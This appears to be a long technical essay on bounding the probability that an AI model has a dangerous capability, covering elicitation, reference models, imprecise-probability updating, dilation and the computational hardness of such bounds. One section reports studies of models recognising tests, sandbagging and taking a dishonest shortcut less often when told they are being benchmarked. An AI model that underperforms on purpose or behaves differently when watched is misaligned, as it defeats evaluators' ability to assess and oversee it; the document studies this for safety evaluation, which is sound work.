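Tests may also underestimate a model's capabilities because a skilled attacker may work harder to elicit them than the evaluators did. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which better prompts, tools and scaffolds improved performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training computation would. AISI describes elicitation as partly a craft, with methods that often do not transfer between models or tasks. Its protocol includes running a pilot study, fixing obvious failures and reporting negative results. These steps make an underestimate less likely, but they do not show how large one could be.

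Assumptions about elicitation can also go out of date. Evaluators limit the tokens, time or money an agent may spend, which doesn't affect the result if the agent would do no better with more. For years, larger budgets mostly didn't help in AISI's cyber tests, where many models soon reached a plateau, but this began to change in November 2025. AISI and Irregular, a security company, found that recent models could make productive use of token budgets 10 to 50 times larger. For the strongest models, a twentyfold increase lengthened the cyber tasks they could reliably finish from roughly 2 hours of human work to 14. An evaluator who assumed in mid-2025, on good evidence, that extra budget made no difference would have been badly wrong about the next generation of models.

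Evaluators should therefore count a run that reached its budget limit as a missing result, not a failure. In the example of 200 tasks, suppose that 30 of the 138 unsuccessful runs stopped because they ran out of tokens. The model might have solved those tasks with more tokens, so the upper end rises from 31% to (12 + 30 + 50) / 200, or 46%.

AISI's data help somewhat to narrow this range. An agent uses millions of tokens on a task that takes a person an hour, and billions on one that takes a week, so evaluators can often tell whether a budget was far too small. AISI is also trying to define minimum informative budgets by checking whether larger budgets still extend what a model can do. A plateau is good evidence about the prompts and scaffold used in the test, but weaker evidence about scaffolds built later.

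### Models that recognise a test

All elicitation assumes that the model is trying to do well. A model that recognises a test might deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (CMS, 2026), a law firm's summary, reports that AISI found in 2025 that models could sometimes sandbag when prompted to, but had no evidence that they did so spontaneously. Since then, it has become common for models to recognise tests. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost never recognising tests to recognising them nearly as often as American models in a few months.

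A model can recognise a test without behaving differently. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar situations from real use. In both, an agent on a long task met a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and had to decide how to respond. All six models did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference to its performance, but telling it the test's purpose had a large effect, which went in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was correct or false. The gap between tests and real use was also largest for the models that most often stated a wrong purpose.

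A smaller experiment had a different result. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) placed models in an environment designed to tempt them into a dishonest shortcut. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line describing the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. The two studies may be compatible, because the added line mentions behaviour and so hints at the test's purpose, while OpenAI's statement said only that a test was under way.

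Together, these two studies make it hard to correct a score for test recognition. OpenAI's tests made models look less safe than they were in use, while a model that behaves like Fable 5.2 would look safer in any test it recognised, so an evaluator cannot simply add a margin on one side. Both studies measured conduct, which bears on the risk event R. Both ends of R's interval depend on how closely use resembles the test. For the capability event D, sandbagging can affect only the upper end, because a model cannot fake a complete success.

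Running more tests does not solve the problem. Kaur considers a model that settles on one strategy as soon as it infers that it is under test. All its results then depend on that strategy, so more tests cannot reveal more about the model's safety than the strategy itself does. If capable and incapable models would both follow a strategy of failing, a thousand failures provide no more information than one.

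Fine-tuning a model on correct solutions can sometimes reveal a hidden ability. Barnett and Thiergart accept that this may work where people can supply examples, such as known software flaws. It cannot work for abilities that no human has, because nobody could write the training data.

### Checking a test against a known capability

The upper end of an interval for D therefore depends on how likely the test was to detect the capability. Evaluators can measure this by running the test on a reference model known to have the capability, much as chemists check a test on a sample known to contain the substance they are looking for. If the test misses the capability in the reference model, a negative result for another model means little. Kaur reports that AI laboratories routinely build reference models but almost never publish how often their tests detect the capability in them.

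*The Elicitation Game* shows one way to make a reference model. The researchers trained language models to reveal a capability only when the prompt contained a password, then tried to draw it out without the password. They report that fine-tuning worked best. Putting a few solved examples in the prompt, or writing the beginning of the model's answer, worked reasonably well. Activation steering, which alters a model's internal signals while it runs, was ineffective. An evaluator who had used only activation steering could therefore have concluded almost nothing from a failure to draw out the capability.

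Suppose evaluators apply their full procedure to 20 independently built reference models that have the capability and detect it in 18. The observed detection rate is 90%, and the exact 95% lower confidence bound is about 72%. If a model without the capability can never pass, a failed test multiplies the odds that the model has the capability by 1 minus the detection rate. This factor is 0.1 at the observed rate and 0.28 at the lower bound. A cautious forecaster would use 0.28 for the upper end of the interval.

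Agreement among several tests cannot replace known cases, where the right answer has been established. Since Dawid and Skene (1979), statisticians have estimated the error rates of several raters without knowing the right answers, but the usual method assumes that the raters err independently. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) points out that without this assumption the data do not determine the error rates. If a model can recognise five tests in the same way, all five may miss the same capability. The paper instead uses known cases to put bounds on a scorer's error rates, and these in turn put bounds on how common the behaviour it looks for is. Suppose a scorer marks 2% of a model's answers as harmful. If known cases show that it catches between 60% and 90% of harmful answers and wrongly marks at most 1% of harmless ones, the true share of harmful answers is between about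 1.1% and 3.3%.

Using a reference model adds the assumption that the test works equally well on the model being evaluated. A password is an artificial way to hide an ability, and fine-tuning may undo it more easily than it would undo sandbagging by a model that recognises the test. For the most dangerous capabilities, there may be no reference model, and building one would create the hazard that the test is meant to detect.

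The contamination model can also represent this doubt, because ε can stand for the probability that a source of information is unreliable. If the evaluators think there is up to a 50% chance that a capable model would hide its ability completely from their procedure, the lowest detection rate falls from 72% to 36%, and a failed test multiplies the odds of D by 0.64 instead of 0.28. Testing hundreds more reference models could at best confirm the 90% rate, which would raise the 36% to 45%. To raise it further, the evaluators would need evidence that the model under test is not hiding its ability.

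## Revising an interval when a new result arrives

Forecasters who use a single probability distribution can update the probability of D after a test result with Bayes' theorem. With a credal set, they apply the theorem to every distribution in the set and report the smallest and largest updated probabilities of D. Walley called this the generalised Bayes rule. Conservative Bayesian inference, described earlier for harm rates, is one application.

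Suppose the assessors in the three-ability example have made all five judgements, which put D between 0.02 and 0.10, and then establish that the model has A. Under each distribution, the updated probability of D is

P(D | A) = p1 / (p1 + p2 + p3 + p4)

Dividing the old bounds by one another can give the wrong interval, because the numerator and denominator must come from the same distribution. If the assessors had established that the model has both A and B, which had a joint probability of 0.04 to 0.10, this method would give a lower figure of 0.02 / 0.10 = 0.2 and an upper figure of 0.10 / 0.04 = 2.5, which is not a probability. The correct interval is 0.5 to 1.

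A ratio is not linear, but a change of scale makes it so, as Biazzo and Gilio (1999), in *A Generalization of the Fundamental Theorem of de Finetti*, show for conditional probabilities in general. Divide all eight unknowns by the probability of the observed event, here A, and call the results q1 to q8. Then q1 + q2 + q3 + q4 = 1, and the updated probability of D is simply q1. The eight new unknowns add up to t = 1 / P(A) instead of 1, so every bound in the old constraints has to be multiplied by t:

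0.2t ≤ 1 ≤ 0.3t (the range for A)

0.04t ≤ q1 + q2 ≤ 0.10t (the range for "A and B")

q1 ≥ 0.5 × (q1 + q2) (the judgement about C)

The first line puts t between 3.33 and 5, so q1 is at most 0.10 × 5 = 0.5 and at least 0.5 × 0.04 × 3.33, or about 0.067. The other constraints don't tighten these limits, so the interval for D moves from 0.02–0.10 to 0.067–0.5. It is now much wider, but only because the assessors found that the model has A. If the model had lacked A, the probability of D would have fallen to exactly 0.

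### Results that may have had probability zero

If the lower probability of the observed result is zero, updating some distributions in the credal set would require dividing by zero. Two simple programs can make opposite errors in this case.

Suppose the assessors have given only the ranges for A, B and C and the judgement that a model with A and B has C with a probability of at least 0.5. They then learn that the model has A and B. The updated interval for D should be 0.5 to 1, which they have practically stated already. But a program that tests each candidate value x by looking for a distribution with p1 = x × (p1 + p2) will accept every x from 0 to 1, because p1 + p2 can be zero. Biazzo and Gilio prove that this happens whenever the assessments allow the observed event to have probability zero. They correct it by running further programs on only the assessments whose conditions also have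 probability zero. Here, that leaves the judgement about C, which restores the interval of 0.5 to 1.

The rescaled program makes the interval too narrow instead, because it considers only distributions that give the result a positive probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as the standard rule for updating a set. In an example adapted from Walley and colleagues, every model with D passes a test, and the assessors' only judgement is that a model without D fails with probability 1. If a model passes, the rescaled program gives D a probability of exactly 1, but under Walley and colleagues' definition the lower probability is 0.

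Their answer seems more reasonable if one lowers the assessed probability of 1 slightly. Suppose one in a billion models without D could pass. The prior probability of D could be far smaller than that, so a pass might well be a false alarm. As with the conflicting conditional assessments earlier, a positive lower probability for the condition, here a pass, removes the problem. If the assessors judge that the model had at least a one-in-a-million chance of passing, both methods give 1.

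### Why an interval of 0 to 1 stays there

The same reasoning applies to less extreme tests. Suppose a test detects D 90% of the time and gives a false positive 5% of the time. A pass then multiplies the odds of D by the likelihood ratio 0.9 / 0.05 = 18, and a failure multiplies them by 0.1 / 0.95, or about 0.105.

| Interval for D before the test | After a pass | After a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
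| 0 to 0.3 | 0 to 0.89 | 0 to 0.04 |
| 0.01 to 0.9 | 0.15 to 0.99 | 0.001 to 0.49 |
| 0.1 to 0.5 | 0.67 to 0.95 | 0.01 to 0.10 |

A vacuous interval comes from a credal set whose distributions give D probabilities arbitrarily close to 0 and to 1. However large the likelihood ratio, some distribution in the set has prior odds low enough that D remains improbable after the update. Ten independent passes would multiply the odds by more than three trillion, and the interval would still be 0 to 1. Only a decisive result, such as a demonstration of the whole capability, can change the interval.

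The second row is the interval from the original three-ability example, and its lower end also stays at zero. A forecaster who reports "0 to 0.3" out of caution can therefore never raise the lower end on ordinary evidence. Even a lower end of 0.01 would rise to 0.15 after one pass.

Philosophers call this belief inertia. Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, argues that it is not a problem for a large class of imprecise beliefs. Walley's beta model, for example, avoids it because the fixed strength s limits how much weight any prior in the set can have against the data. That model updates on repeated observations, but D is a single fact about one AI model, so the AI model's own test runs cannot serve as those observations. Evaluators could instead treat the AI model as the next in a series. If 2 of 10 comparable earlier models had D, the formula with s = 2 gives a starting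 interval of 0.17 to 0.33. However, newer models are usually more capable, so the earlier ones may not be comparable.

### A test that may be reversed

A test dilates D if, for every possible result, the old interval lies strictly inside the new one.

Suppose that D has a probability of exactly 0.1 and that a test would always be right, except that with some unknown probability e its result is reversed. Whether this happens does not depend on D. A swapped label in the scoring program would have this effect. Bayes' theorem gives

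P(D | positive) = 0.1 × (1 − e) / (0.1 × (1 − e) + 0.9 × e)

and the formula for a negative result exchanges e and 1 − e.

| Probability of reversal | D after a positive result | D after a negative result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.68 | 0.006 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.95 | 0.006 | 0.68 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |

If e can be anything from 0 to 1, either result widens the exact 0.1 to an interval of 0 to 1. If e is at most 0.05, only the first two rows and the values between them remain, so a positive result gives an interval of 0.68 to 1 and a negative result gives 0 to 0.006.

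Dilation occurs here exactly when e may lie on either side of 0.5, the value at which the result is independent of D. The dilation can be slight, as when e is between 0.4 and 0.6 and either result gives an interval of about 0.07 to 0.14. Seidenfeld and Wasserman proved in 1993 that, for a credal set that includes its limits and all weighted averages of its members, dilation requires at least one distribution in the set that makes the event and the result independent. They also proved that the lowest updated probability must come from distributions in which the result counts against the event, and the highest from distributions in which it counts in favour. Pedersen and Wheeler extended these findings to a necessary and sufficient condition in *Demystifying Dilation*.

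Dilation does not require a reversed test. If we know only the three ranges for A, B and C, learning that the model has C widens the interval for A from 0.2–0.3 to 0–0.75, and learning that it lacks C widens it to 0–0.6. This happens because we don't know how A and C depend on each other. A model that recognises a test and fails on purpose does not by itself cause dilation. If the probability of D starts at 0.1 and only a model with D can pass, a pass still proves that the model has D, and a failure leaves the probability between 0 and 0.1.

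Repeating a test does not necessarily narrow the interval. Suppose evaluators run the reversible test 100 times and get 95 positive results, with an independent chance of reversal on each run. Either the model has D and the test is reversed about 5% of the time, or it lacks D and the test is reversed about 95% of the time, so the interval is still 0 to 1. *Divisive conditioning* (1997) shows that in certain statistical models dilation also occurs in the limit as data accumulate.

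### Should a forecaster refuse the test?

One argument against intervals runs as follows:

1. A forecaster whose interval is sure to widen will decide worse after the test than before it.
2. Such a forecaster should therefore refuse the test, even if it is free.
3. It is never rational to refuse free evidence before a decision.

The last premise comes from a theorem that I. J. Good published in 1967. Under the theorem's assumptions, someone who holds a single probability distribution and maximises expected utility can expect free information to help them, or at least not to hurt them. Wasserman and Seidenfeld acknowledge that dilation conflicts with this result in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference* (1994).

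The conflict arises, for example, when a forecaster is offered a ticket on D at a price of 0.05. Before the reversible test, the ticket has an expected gain of 0.05, so the forecaster buys it. After either result, the lower probability of D is 0, so the forecaster declines it. By their earlier standards, the forecaster would be better off paying 0.04 not to hear the result.

The first premise assumes that the forecaster decides afresh after the test. They could instead decide beforehand to buy the ticket whatever the result, a plan with an expected gain of 0.05 under every distribution in the set. For someone with a single distribution, choosing a whole plan and choosing step by step lead to the same decisions. Pedersen and Wheeler, following Seidenfeld, point out that this does not hold for credal sets, and they criticize Elga's problem about sequences of bets for assuming that it does.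 The plan's drawback is that the forecaster may have to buy the ticket when their updated interval no longer supports doing so.

Other writers apply the third premise only to useful evidence and change the updating rule. Henry Kyburg's theory always uses the most precise estimate available, so D would stay at 0.1, but this departs from Bayes' theorem. Peter Grünwald and Joseph Halpern proposed first checking whether a particular result is worth updating on. Bradley and Steele, in *Uncertainty, learning, and the “Problem” of dilation*, consider a different updating rule and a ban on credal sets that permit dilation. Evaluators would find a ban hard to justify, because they would have to claim knowledge of the test's reliability that they don't have.

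Evaluators still have a reason to run the test, because they can keep a positive result that they cannot yet interpret. If they later show that e is at most 0.05, they can apply this bound to the original credal set and use the same result to put D between 0.68 and 1.

### A change that the forecaster can foresee

Critics also appeal to Bas van Fraassen's Reflection Principle, which requires present beliefs to agree with the beliefs one expects to have later. Under this principle, a forecaster who knows that tomorrow's interval will be 0 to 1, whatever happens, should adopt that interval today, even though that means giving up a well-founded 0.1 because of a test that nobody has run. Topey argues in *Coin flips, credences, and the Reflection Principle* that Joyce's account of imprecise belief is inconsistent when combined with Reflection. Defenders of Joyce's account must then either give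 a compelling reason to reject the principle or accept exact probabilities in the disputed case.

Each distribution on its own does satisfy a version of Reflection. For e = 0.05, a positive result has a probability of 0.14, and the weighted average of the two updated values is 0.14 × 0.68 + 0.86 × 0.006, or 0.1. After a positive result, the distributions that make D probable are those with a low e, and after a negative result they are those with a high e. The two credal sets therefore differ even though both have the bounds 0 and 1, so the forecaster does not foresee one particular state of belief.

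This answers the objection that the forecaster already knows what their opinion will be tomorrow. It is less helpful to a reader who receives only the two bounds, because they will see the same interval and act the same way after either result.

### White's coin and Joyce's reply

White's version of the problem uses two coins. The first is known to be fair, and nothing is known about the bias of the second. Someone tosses both out of sight and announces only whether they match. If the second coin lands heads with probability b, then after the announcement "match" the probability that the first landed heads is also b. Because b is unknown, that probability dilates from 0.5 to nearly the whole range from 0 to 1. The problem has the same structure as the reversible test, with the fair coin in place of D.

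White finds this absurd. Learning that a fair coin matches a coin we know nothing about seems to tell us nothing about the fair coin, so its probability should remain 0.5. But that probability remains 0.5 under every distribution only if b is exactly 0.5, and then the second coin has an exact probability too. White concludes that the example refutes imprecise probabilities.

Joyce argues that a result can be relevant to an event even when we don't know how the two are connected. A result can be uninformative because it is independent of the event or because its connection to the event is unknown. The announcement is of the second kind, and Joyce calls it "highly evidentially relevant" to the first toss. Someone who then learned that the second coin was heavily biased towards heads would become confident that the first had landed heads, which could not happen if the announcement were independent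 of the first toss.

Pedersen and Wheeler think White and Joyce are each partly right. With a single distribution, two events are independent if and only if learning about one leaves the probability of the other unchanged. With a credal set, complete independence requires the probabilities to multiply under every distribution, while irrelevance requires only that learning about one event leaves the bounds on the other's probability unchanged. One event can be irrelevant to another without the reverse being true. Pedersen and Wheeler hold that the announcement can depend on the first toss, as Joyce says, and still be irrelevant to the estimate, as White says. On their view, a forecaster who knows that a result is irrelevant should keep the original estimate instead of letting it dilate. This departs from the generalised Bayes rule, because the fair coin's probability is exact and under that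 rule it could stay at 0.5 only if b equalled 0.5.

Joyce's position is more convincing for the reversible test. The result is relevant to D for every value of e except 0.5, so the evaluators do not know that it is irrelevant. They do not know whether a positive result should raise or lower D, but they can use reference models to try to find out. If they can show that the reversal rate is at most 28%, which corresponds to the earlier lower bound of 72% on detection, D is between 0.22 and 1 after a positive result and between 0 and 0.04 after a negative one.

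## Computing bounds over many tests

The three-ability example has only eight joint outcomes, so a linear program can include them all. Each additional yes-or-no question doubles the number. Ten questions have up to 1,024 joint outcomes, 30 have about a billion and 100 have about 10^30. At 8 bytes per probability, storing one distribution takes about 8 kilobytes for ten questions and almost 9 gigabytes for 30. Listing all the outcomes for 100 questions at a billion per second would take about 40 trillion years.

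Logical dependencies between tests sometimes rule out most combinations of results. If a model must complete the 32 steps of a simulated attack in order, a run can end in only 33 ways, from no steps completed to all 32, instead of about 4 billion. Most test suites have no fixed order.

Assessors can't reliably avoid the problem by checking their assessments a few at a time, because each small group can be consistent even when the full set is not. Suppose three teams investigate why a model failed a task. One gives a probability of 0.5 that the model lacks the ability, another gives 0.5 that it ran out of tokens, and the third gives 0.5 that it failed on purpose. They agree that no two of these explanations can both be true. Any two of the assessments are consistent, because two exclusive events can each have a probability of 0.5. But all three together would need a total probability of 1.5,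 so no joint distribution fits them.

Finger (2019), in *Quantitative Logic Reasoning*, gives a medical example with the same structure. A doctor believes that a disease appears only in people with at least two of three genes, and finds each gene in 60% of patients. The figures for any two genes fit the hypothesis, but all three together do not, because patients have 1.8 of the genes on average and the hypothesis requires at least 2.

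### Probabilistic satisfiability

The general problem is called probabilistic satisfiability. Each statement in a list combines yes-or-no questions using "and", "or" and "not", and is assigned a probability or a bound on its probability. The task is to decide whether any distribution over the joint outcomes satisfies all of these probabilities and bounds. Boole posed the problem, and several people rediscovered it before Nils Nilsson introduced it to artificial intelligence research in 1986.

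Morales-Luna (2018), in *A Geometric Presentation of Probabilistic Satisfiability*, also states the version that produces bounds. Let u be the list of 2^n unknown probabilities, and let V be a table with a row for each assessed statement and a column for each joint outcome. An entry of V is 1 if the statement is true in that outcome and 0 if it is false. The lower probability of D is the smallest total probability of the outcomes that include D, subject to

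a ≤ V × u ≤ b, with no entry of u negative and all entries adding up to 1

where a and b are the assessed lower and upper bounds. This is the linear program from the three-ability example, with 2^n unknowns instead of eight.

Assessors can find the bounds with a program that only checks consistency. To find the upper probability of D, they add the assessment "D has a probability of at least 0.5" and check whether the list is still consistent. If it is, they try 0.75, and if not, 0.25. Each check halves the remaining range, so ten checks locate the upper probability to within 0.001. *Coherence of probabilistic constraints on Nash equilibria* (Preto, Fermé and Finger, 2022) uses this method for a closely related problem, in which an observer assigns probabilities to the moves players will make in a game.

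Georgakopoulos, Kavvadias and Papadimitriou proved in 1988 that probabilistic satisfiability is NP-complete. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed proof of a "yes" answer in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A problem in NP is NP-complete if a polynomial-time method for solving it would give one for every problem in NP. Whether such a method exists is the P versus NP problem.

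Probabilistic satisfiability belongs to NP because a consistent list of k assessments always has a short proof of consistency, namely a distribution that gives positive probability to at most k + 1 joint outcomes. If a distribution fits the assessments but uses more outcomes than that, there are more unknowns than equations (one for each assessed statement and one for the total), so we can shift probability among the outcomes without changing any assessed figure. If we keep shifting in the same direction, some outcome's probability reaches zero. We can then drop that outcome and repeat the process until at most k + 1 remain. In the three-ability example, the distribution that gave D its upper probability of 0.3 used four outcomes for three assessments.

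The problem is as hard as any in NP because it includes satisfiability (SAT), the NP-complete problem of deciding whether a list of logical statements can all be true at once. If every assessed probability is 1, a distribution exists exactly when some joint outcome makes every statement true.

Bounds on expectations can be hard to compute even when the rules behind them are easy to satisfy. Suppose evaluators know only that certain pairs of 100 abilities never occur together. A model with none of the abilities satisfies these rules. But the upper expectation of the number of abilities is the size of the largest group that contains no excluded pair. Finding that group is equivalent to finding the largest set of people in a social network who all know each other, an NP-hard problem called Clique.

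Even approximate bounds can be hard to compute. Preto and colleagues prove that no polynomial-time method can find the bounds in their game problem to arbitrary precision unless P = NP. Approximation is also hard for probabilistic satisfiability. With no assessments, the upper probability of a logical statement is 1 if some joint outcome makes it true and 0 otherwise, so any method with a guaranteed error below 0.5 would solve SAT.

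The problem remains NP-complete with conditional assessments such as "C has a probability of at least 0.5, given A and B". According to Finger, constraints that combine different conditions make it PSPACE-complete, which most computer scientists believe is harder.

### Proving that a bound is reached, and that it holds

A claim about an upper probability has two parts, and NP-hardness affects them differently. If an evaluator with 200 assessments about 100 questions reports that the upper probability of D is 0.10, the evaluator is claiming that some distribution in the credal set gives D a probability of 0.10 and that none gives it a higher one.

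The evaluator can prove the first half with a table of at most 202 joint outcomes, one more than usual because the table must also match the figure for D. Each row lists an outcome's 100 answers and its probability. An auditor's computer can add up the rows and compare the totals with the assessments in a fraction of a second.

The proof of the second half is a dual certificate, the set of weights that turns accepted bets into a bound on D. It is even shorter, with one weight for each assessment. But the auditor has to check that the inequality holds in every joint outcome, which took three rows in the earlier example and would now mean considering 10^30 outcomes. The auditor could instead search for an outcome that violates the inequality. Finding one would disprove the certificate, but confirming the certificate requires showing that none exists, which is in general as hard as proving that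 a list of logical statements can't all be true.

Once someone has found the distribution, it is easy to verify that D could have a probability as high as 0.10. Verifying that the probability can be no higher than that may be hard, even with the certificate. Most complexity theorists expect that some valid bounds have no short proof of any kind.

Some certificates are still simple. For example, the earlier ceiling of 0.10 on D, which came from the limit on "A and B", holds no matter how many other questions there are. Many SAT solvers, which search for an outcome that satisfies a list of logical statements, can also save a record of a failed search for a second program to check, though the record may be very long.

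### Column generation

Because k + 1 outcomes are enough, a program doesn't need to store all 2^n. Column generation starts with a short list of joint outcomes and adds one whenever it would help. (The name refers to the columns of the table V.) Finger describes a version for checking exact assessments:

1. Separate the logic from the probabilities. For an assessment such as "A or B has a probability of 0.75", add a new question that is true exactly when "A or B" is. This leaves a set of logical rules, and k probabilities that each concern a single question.
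2. List k + 1 outcomes that can reproduce those probabilities, even if some of them break the rules.
3. Solve a small linear program for the distribution over the listed outcomes that matches the k probabilities and puts as little probability as possible on forbidden outcomes. If that amount is zero, the assessments are consistent, and the distribution proves it.
4. Take the dual weights from this program. There is one weight for each assessed question and one for the requirement that the probabilities add up to 1.
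5. Search for an outcome that obeys every rule and has a positive score. The score is the weight for the total plus the weights of all the questions with the answer "yes". The program translates the condition on the score into logical statements, adds them to the rules and passes them all to a SAT solver.
6. If the solver finds such an outcome, add it to the list and return to step 3. If the solver proves that there is none, the assessments contradict each other.

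The search in step 5 replaces going through all 2^n outcomes. The three explanations for a model's failure, labelled X, Y and Z, show how it works. The first list contains "none", "X only", "X and Y" and "all three", and the last two are forbidden.

| Round | Distribution over listed outcomes | Probability on forbidden outcomes | Result of the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none 0.5, all three 0.5 | 0.5 | "Y only" |
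| 2 | none 0.5, all three 0.5 | 0.5 | "Z only" |
| 3 | X only 0.25, Y only 0.25, Z only 0.25, all three 0.25 | 0.25 | no outcome left |

In the third round, the weight for the total is −0.5 and each explanation has a weight of 0.5. An outcome has a positive score only if at least two explanations are true, which the rules forbid, so the search fails. The teams' probabilities contradict the rules because they imply an average score of −0.5 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.25, but every permitted outcome has a score of 0 or less.

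The outcome added after the first round did not reduce the probability on forbidden outcomes. The simplex method, the standard way to solve the small linear program, can take very many steps like this that make no progress, which Nakharutai and colleagues call stalling. Finger proves that column generation stops with the right answer, but gives no polynomial limit on the number of rounds. In principle, it could take as many as about 2^k rounds.

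To compute a bound instead of checking consistency, the program starts from a distribution that fits the assessments. It maximises the probability of D over the listed outcomes and searches for an unlisted outcome that could raise it. Once the search rules out any such outcome, the maximum is the upper probability. One could also translate the problem into a single SAT problem, but Finger reports that this is too inefficient because the number of variables grows with the cube of the problem's size.

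When a problem is small enough to list every outcome, the choice of solver matters less than the number of questions. Nakharutai and colleagues generated random sets of assessments, some of which incurred sure loss, and timed three ways of solving the linear programs. The methods were about equally fast on small problems. On large ones, their improved version of the primal-dual method, which moves through the interior of the set of solutions instead of along its edges, was at least three times as fast as the others. Part of the improvement comes from stopping as soon as the solver finds a package of accepted bets that loses in every outcome, since a larger package of the same bets would only lose more. A threefold speedup is useful to someone who runs many checks, but it offsets fewer than two additional questions, because two questions multiply the number of outcomes by four.

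### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

NP-completeness alone does not imply that the time needed grows exponentially. Computer scientists drew that conclusion from a stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999. It concerns 3-SAT, the version of SAT in which every statement is an "or" of three questions or their negations. Under ETH, there is a number c above zero such that every method for 3-SAT with n questions takes at least 2^(cn) steps on some problems. Since every 3-SAT problem is also a probabilistic satisfiability problem with the same n questions, ETH implies that checking assessments takes exponential time in the worst case.

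ETH is false. In October 2026 OpenAI released a refutation that its AI had found, and Lance Fortnow explained the result in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog he writes with Bill Gasarch. For 3-SAT with n questions and m statements, the new algorithm takes at most

(n + m)^O(1) × 2^O(n × log log n / √(log n))

steps, where each O stands for a constant factor or exponent. The Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, which made a similar claim about longer statements, is false too. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) contains a separate refutation, whose core algorithm an internal version of the company's Claude model found without human input. Both algorithms also count the joint outcomes that satisfy the statements, and both companies produced versions of their proofs that a computer can check.

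The new bound multiplies the n in the exponent by a factor that shrinks very slowly towards zero as n grows, whereas under ETH no such factor could fall below c. With base-2 logarithms and without the unknown constant, the factor is about 1 for 100 questions, is still 1 for 65,536, and reaches one half only at 2^256 questions (about 10^77).

The algorithm gives no practical speed-up, so evaluators who compute bounds have no reason to change their software. Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from OpenAI's own settings that the algorithm tries every possible outcome whenever a problem has fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. No computer could store a problem that large. People have discussed adapting the algorithm for practical use, but Fortnow predicts in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version will ever beat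 conflict-driven clause learning, a method many SAT solvers use. A solver using this method tries out answers and records the cause of each contradiction as a new rule so that it doesn't repeat the mistake.

Theoretical arguments that assumed ETH no longer support the claim that exponential time is unavoidable, though Fortnow points out that their conclusions may still be true. The proof that probabilistic satisfiability is NP-complete never used ETH, so it still stands, and P versus NP remains open.

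Some of the conclusions did fail, including ETH's implication that Clique takes exponential time in the number of members of the network. Translating Clique into 3-SAT requires expressing "the group has at least g members" in logical statements, and the number of extra variables this takes is only proportional to the number of members. The new algorithm therefore also solves Clique in less than exponential time. The search step of column generation differs because it adds up weights instead of counting members, and each additional digit in the weights requires more variables. Fortnow describes a similar obstacle for Subset Sum (choosing numbers that add up to a target) and the Traveling Salesman problem. Translating them into 3-SAT creates so many variables that the new algorithm does not improve on the best methods, which still take roughly 2^(n/2) and 2^n steps respectively.

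In *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Gasarch suggests replacing ETH with a weaker hypothesis, that for some c between 0 and 1 no algorithm solves 3-SAT in about 2^(n^c) steps. If this holds for c = 0.9, the hardest problems with 100 questions could still take around 10^19 steps. But it is a conjecture, and Gasarch had believed ETH too. An evaluator who reports that exact bounds were out of reach should therefore say that the available solvers did not find them, not that no method could.

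### Interchangeable tests

The number of unknowns falls sharply if the tests are exchangeable, meaning that any reordering of the results has the same probability as the original order. For example, passing only the first 12 of 100 tests is as probable as passing only the last 12. All joint outcomes with the same number of passes have the same probability, so a distribution needs only 101 numbers, one for each number of passes from 0 to 100, instead of about 10^30.

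Suppose assessors give each of 100 tasks a probability between 0.1 and 0.2 that the model can solve it, and want to know the probability that it can solve at least half. The expected number solved is between 10 and 20, and the probability of solving 50 or more is between 0 and 0.4. It reaches 0.4 if the model solves exactly 50 tasks with probability 0.4 and none otherwise. Any higher probability would push the expected number above 20. If the tasks were independent, the probability would be at most about 2 in 100 billion.

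A judgement about pairs of tasks narrows the interval. Suppose the assessors also judge that the model has at most a 0.05 probability of solving both tasks in any given pair. There are 4,950 pairs, so the expected number of pairs solved is at most 247.5. A model that solves 50 tasks solves 1,225 pairs, so the upper probability falls from 0.4 to 247.5 / 1,225, or about 0.20. An auditor can confirm this by checking the certificate for only 101 counts.

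These calculations hold even if the tasks aren't interchangeable. The assessors gave every task the same range and every pair the same limit, and the event they asked about depends only on how many tasks are solved. Averaging any distribution that fits their assessments over all reorderings of the tasks produces one that treats all tasks alike, still fits the assessments and gives the same probability of solving at least half. Assuming interchangeability therefore excludes no possible value of that probability, so the interval is exact with or without the assumption.

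The interchangeability assumption does matter for events that single out particular tasks. If the model is certain to solve exactly 12 of 100 interchangeable tasks, then each task, including the hardest, has a 0.12 probability of being solved. Without interchangeability, the probability for the hardest task could be anywhere from 0 to 1. Evaluators can instead record whether the hardest task is solved and count successes only among the other 99, which gives 2 × 100 = 200 combinations. If the 100 tasks come in five families of 20 and are interchangeable only within each family, there are 21^5, or about 4 million, combinations of counts, which a program could still list in full.

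### Credal networks and independence

When tests differ too much to be interchangeable, assessors may still be able to say which questions affect each other directly. A Bayesian network is a diagram with an arrow from each question to those it directly affects. Each question also has a table giving the probabilities of its answers for each combination of answers to the questions that point to it. Missing arrows represent assumptions of independence. A credal network has the same form but allows probability intervals in the tables.

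Suppose a model's ability to find software flaws (A) affects its ability to exploit them (B), which affects its ability to take control of a server (C). There is no direct arrow from A to C, so once we know whether the model has B, learning whether it has A does not change the probability of C. The assessors provide five intervals:

| Condition | Probability |
|---|---|
| A | 0.2 to 0.3 |
| B, if the model has A | 0.6 to 0.8 |
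| B, if the model lacks A | 0.1 to 0.2 |
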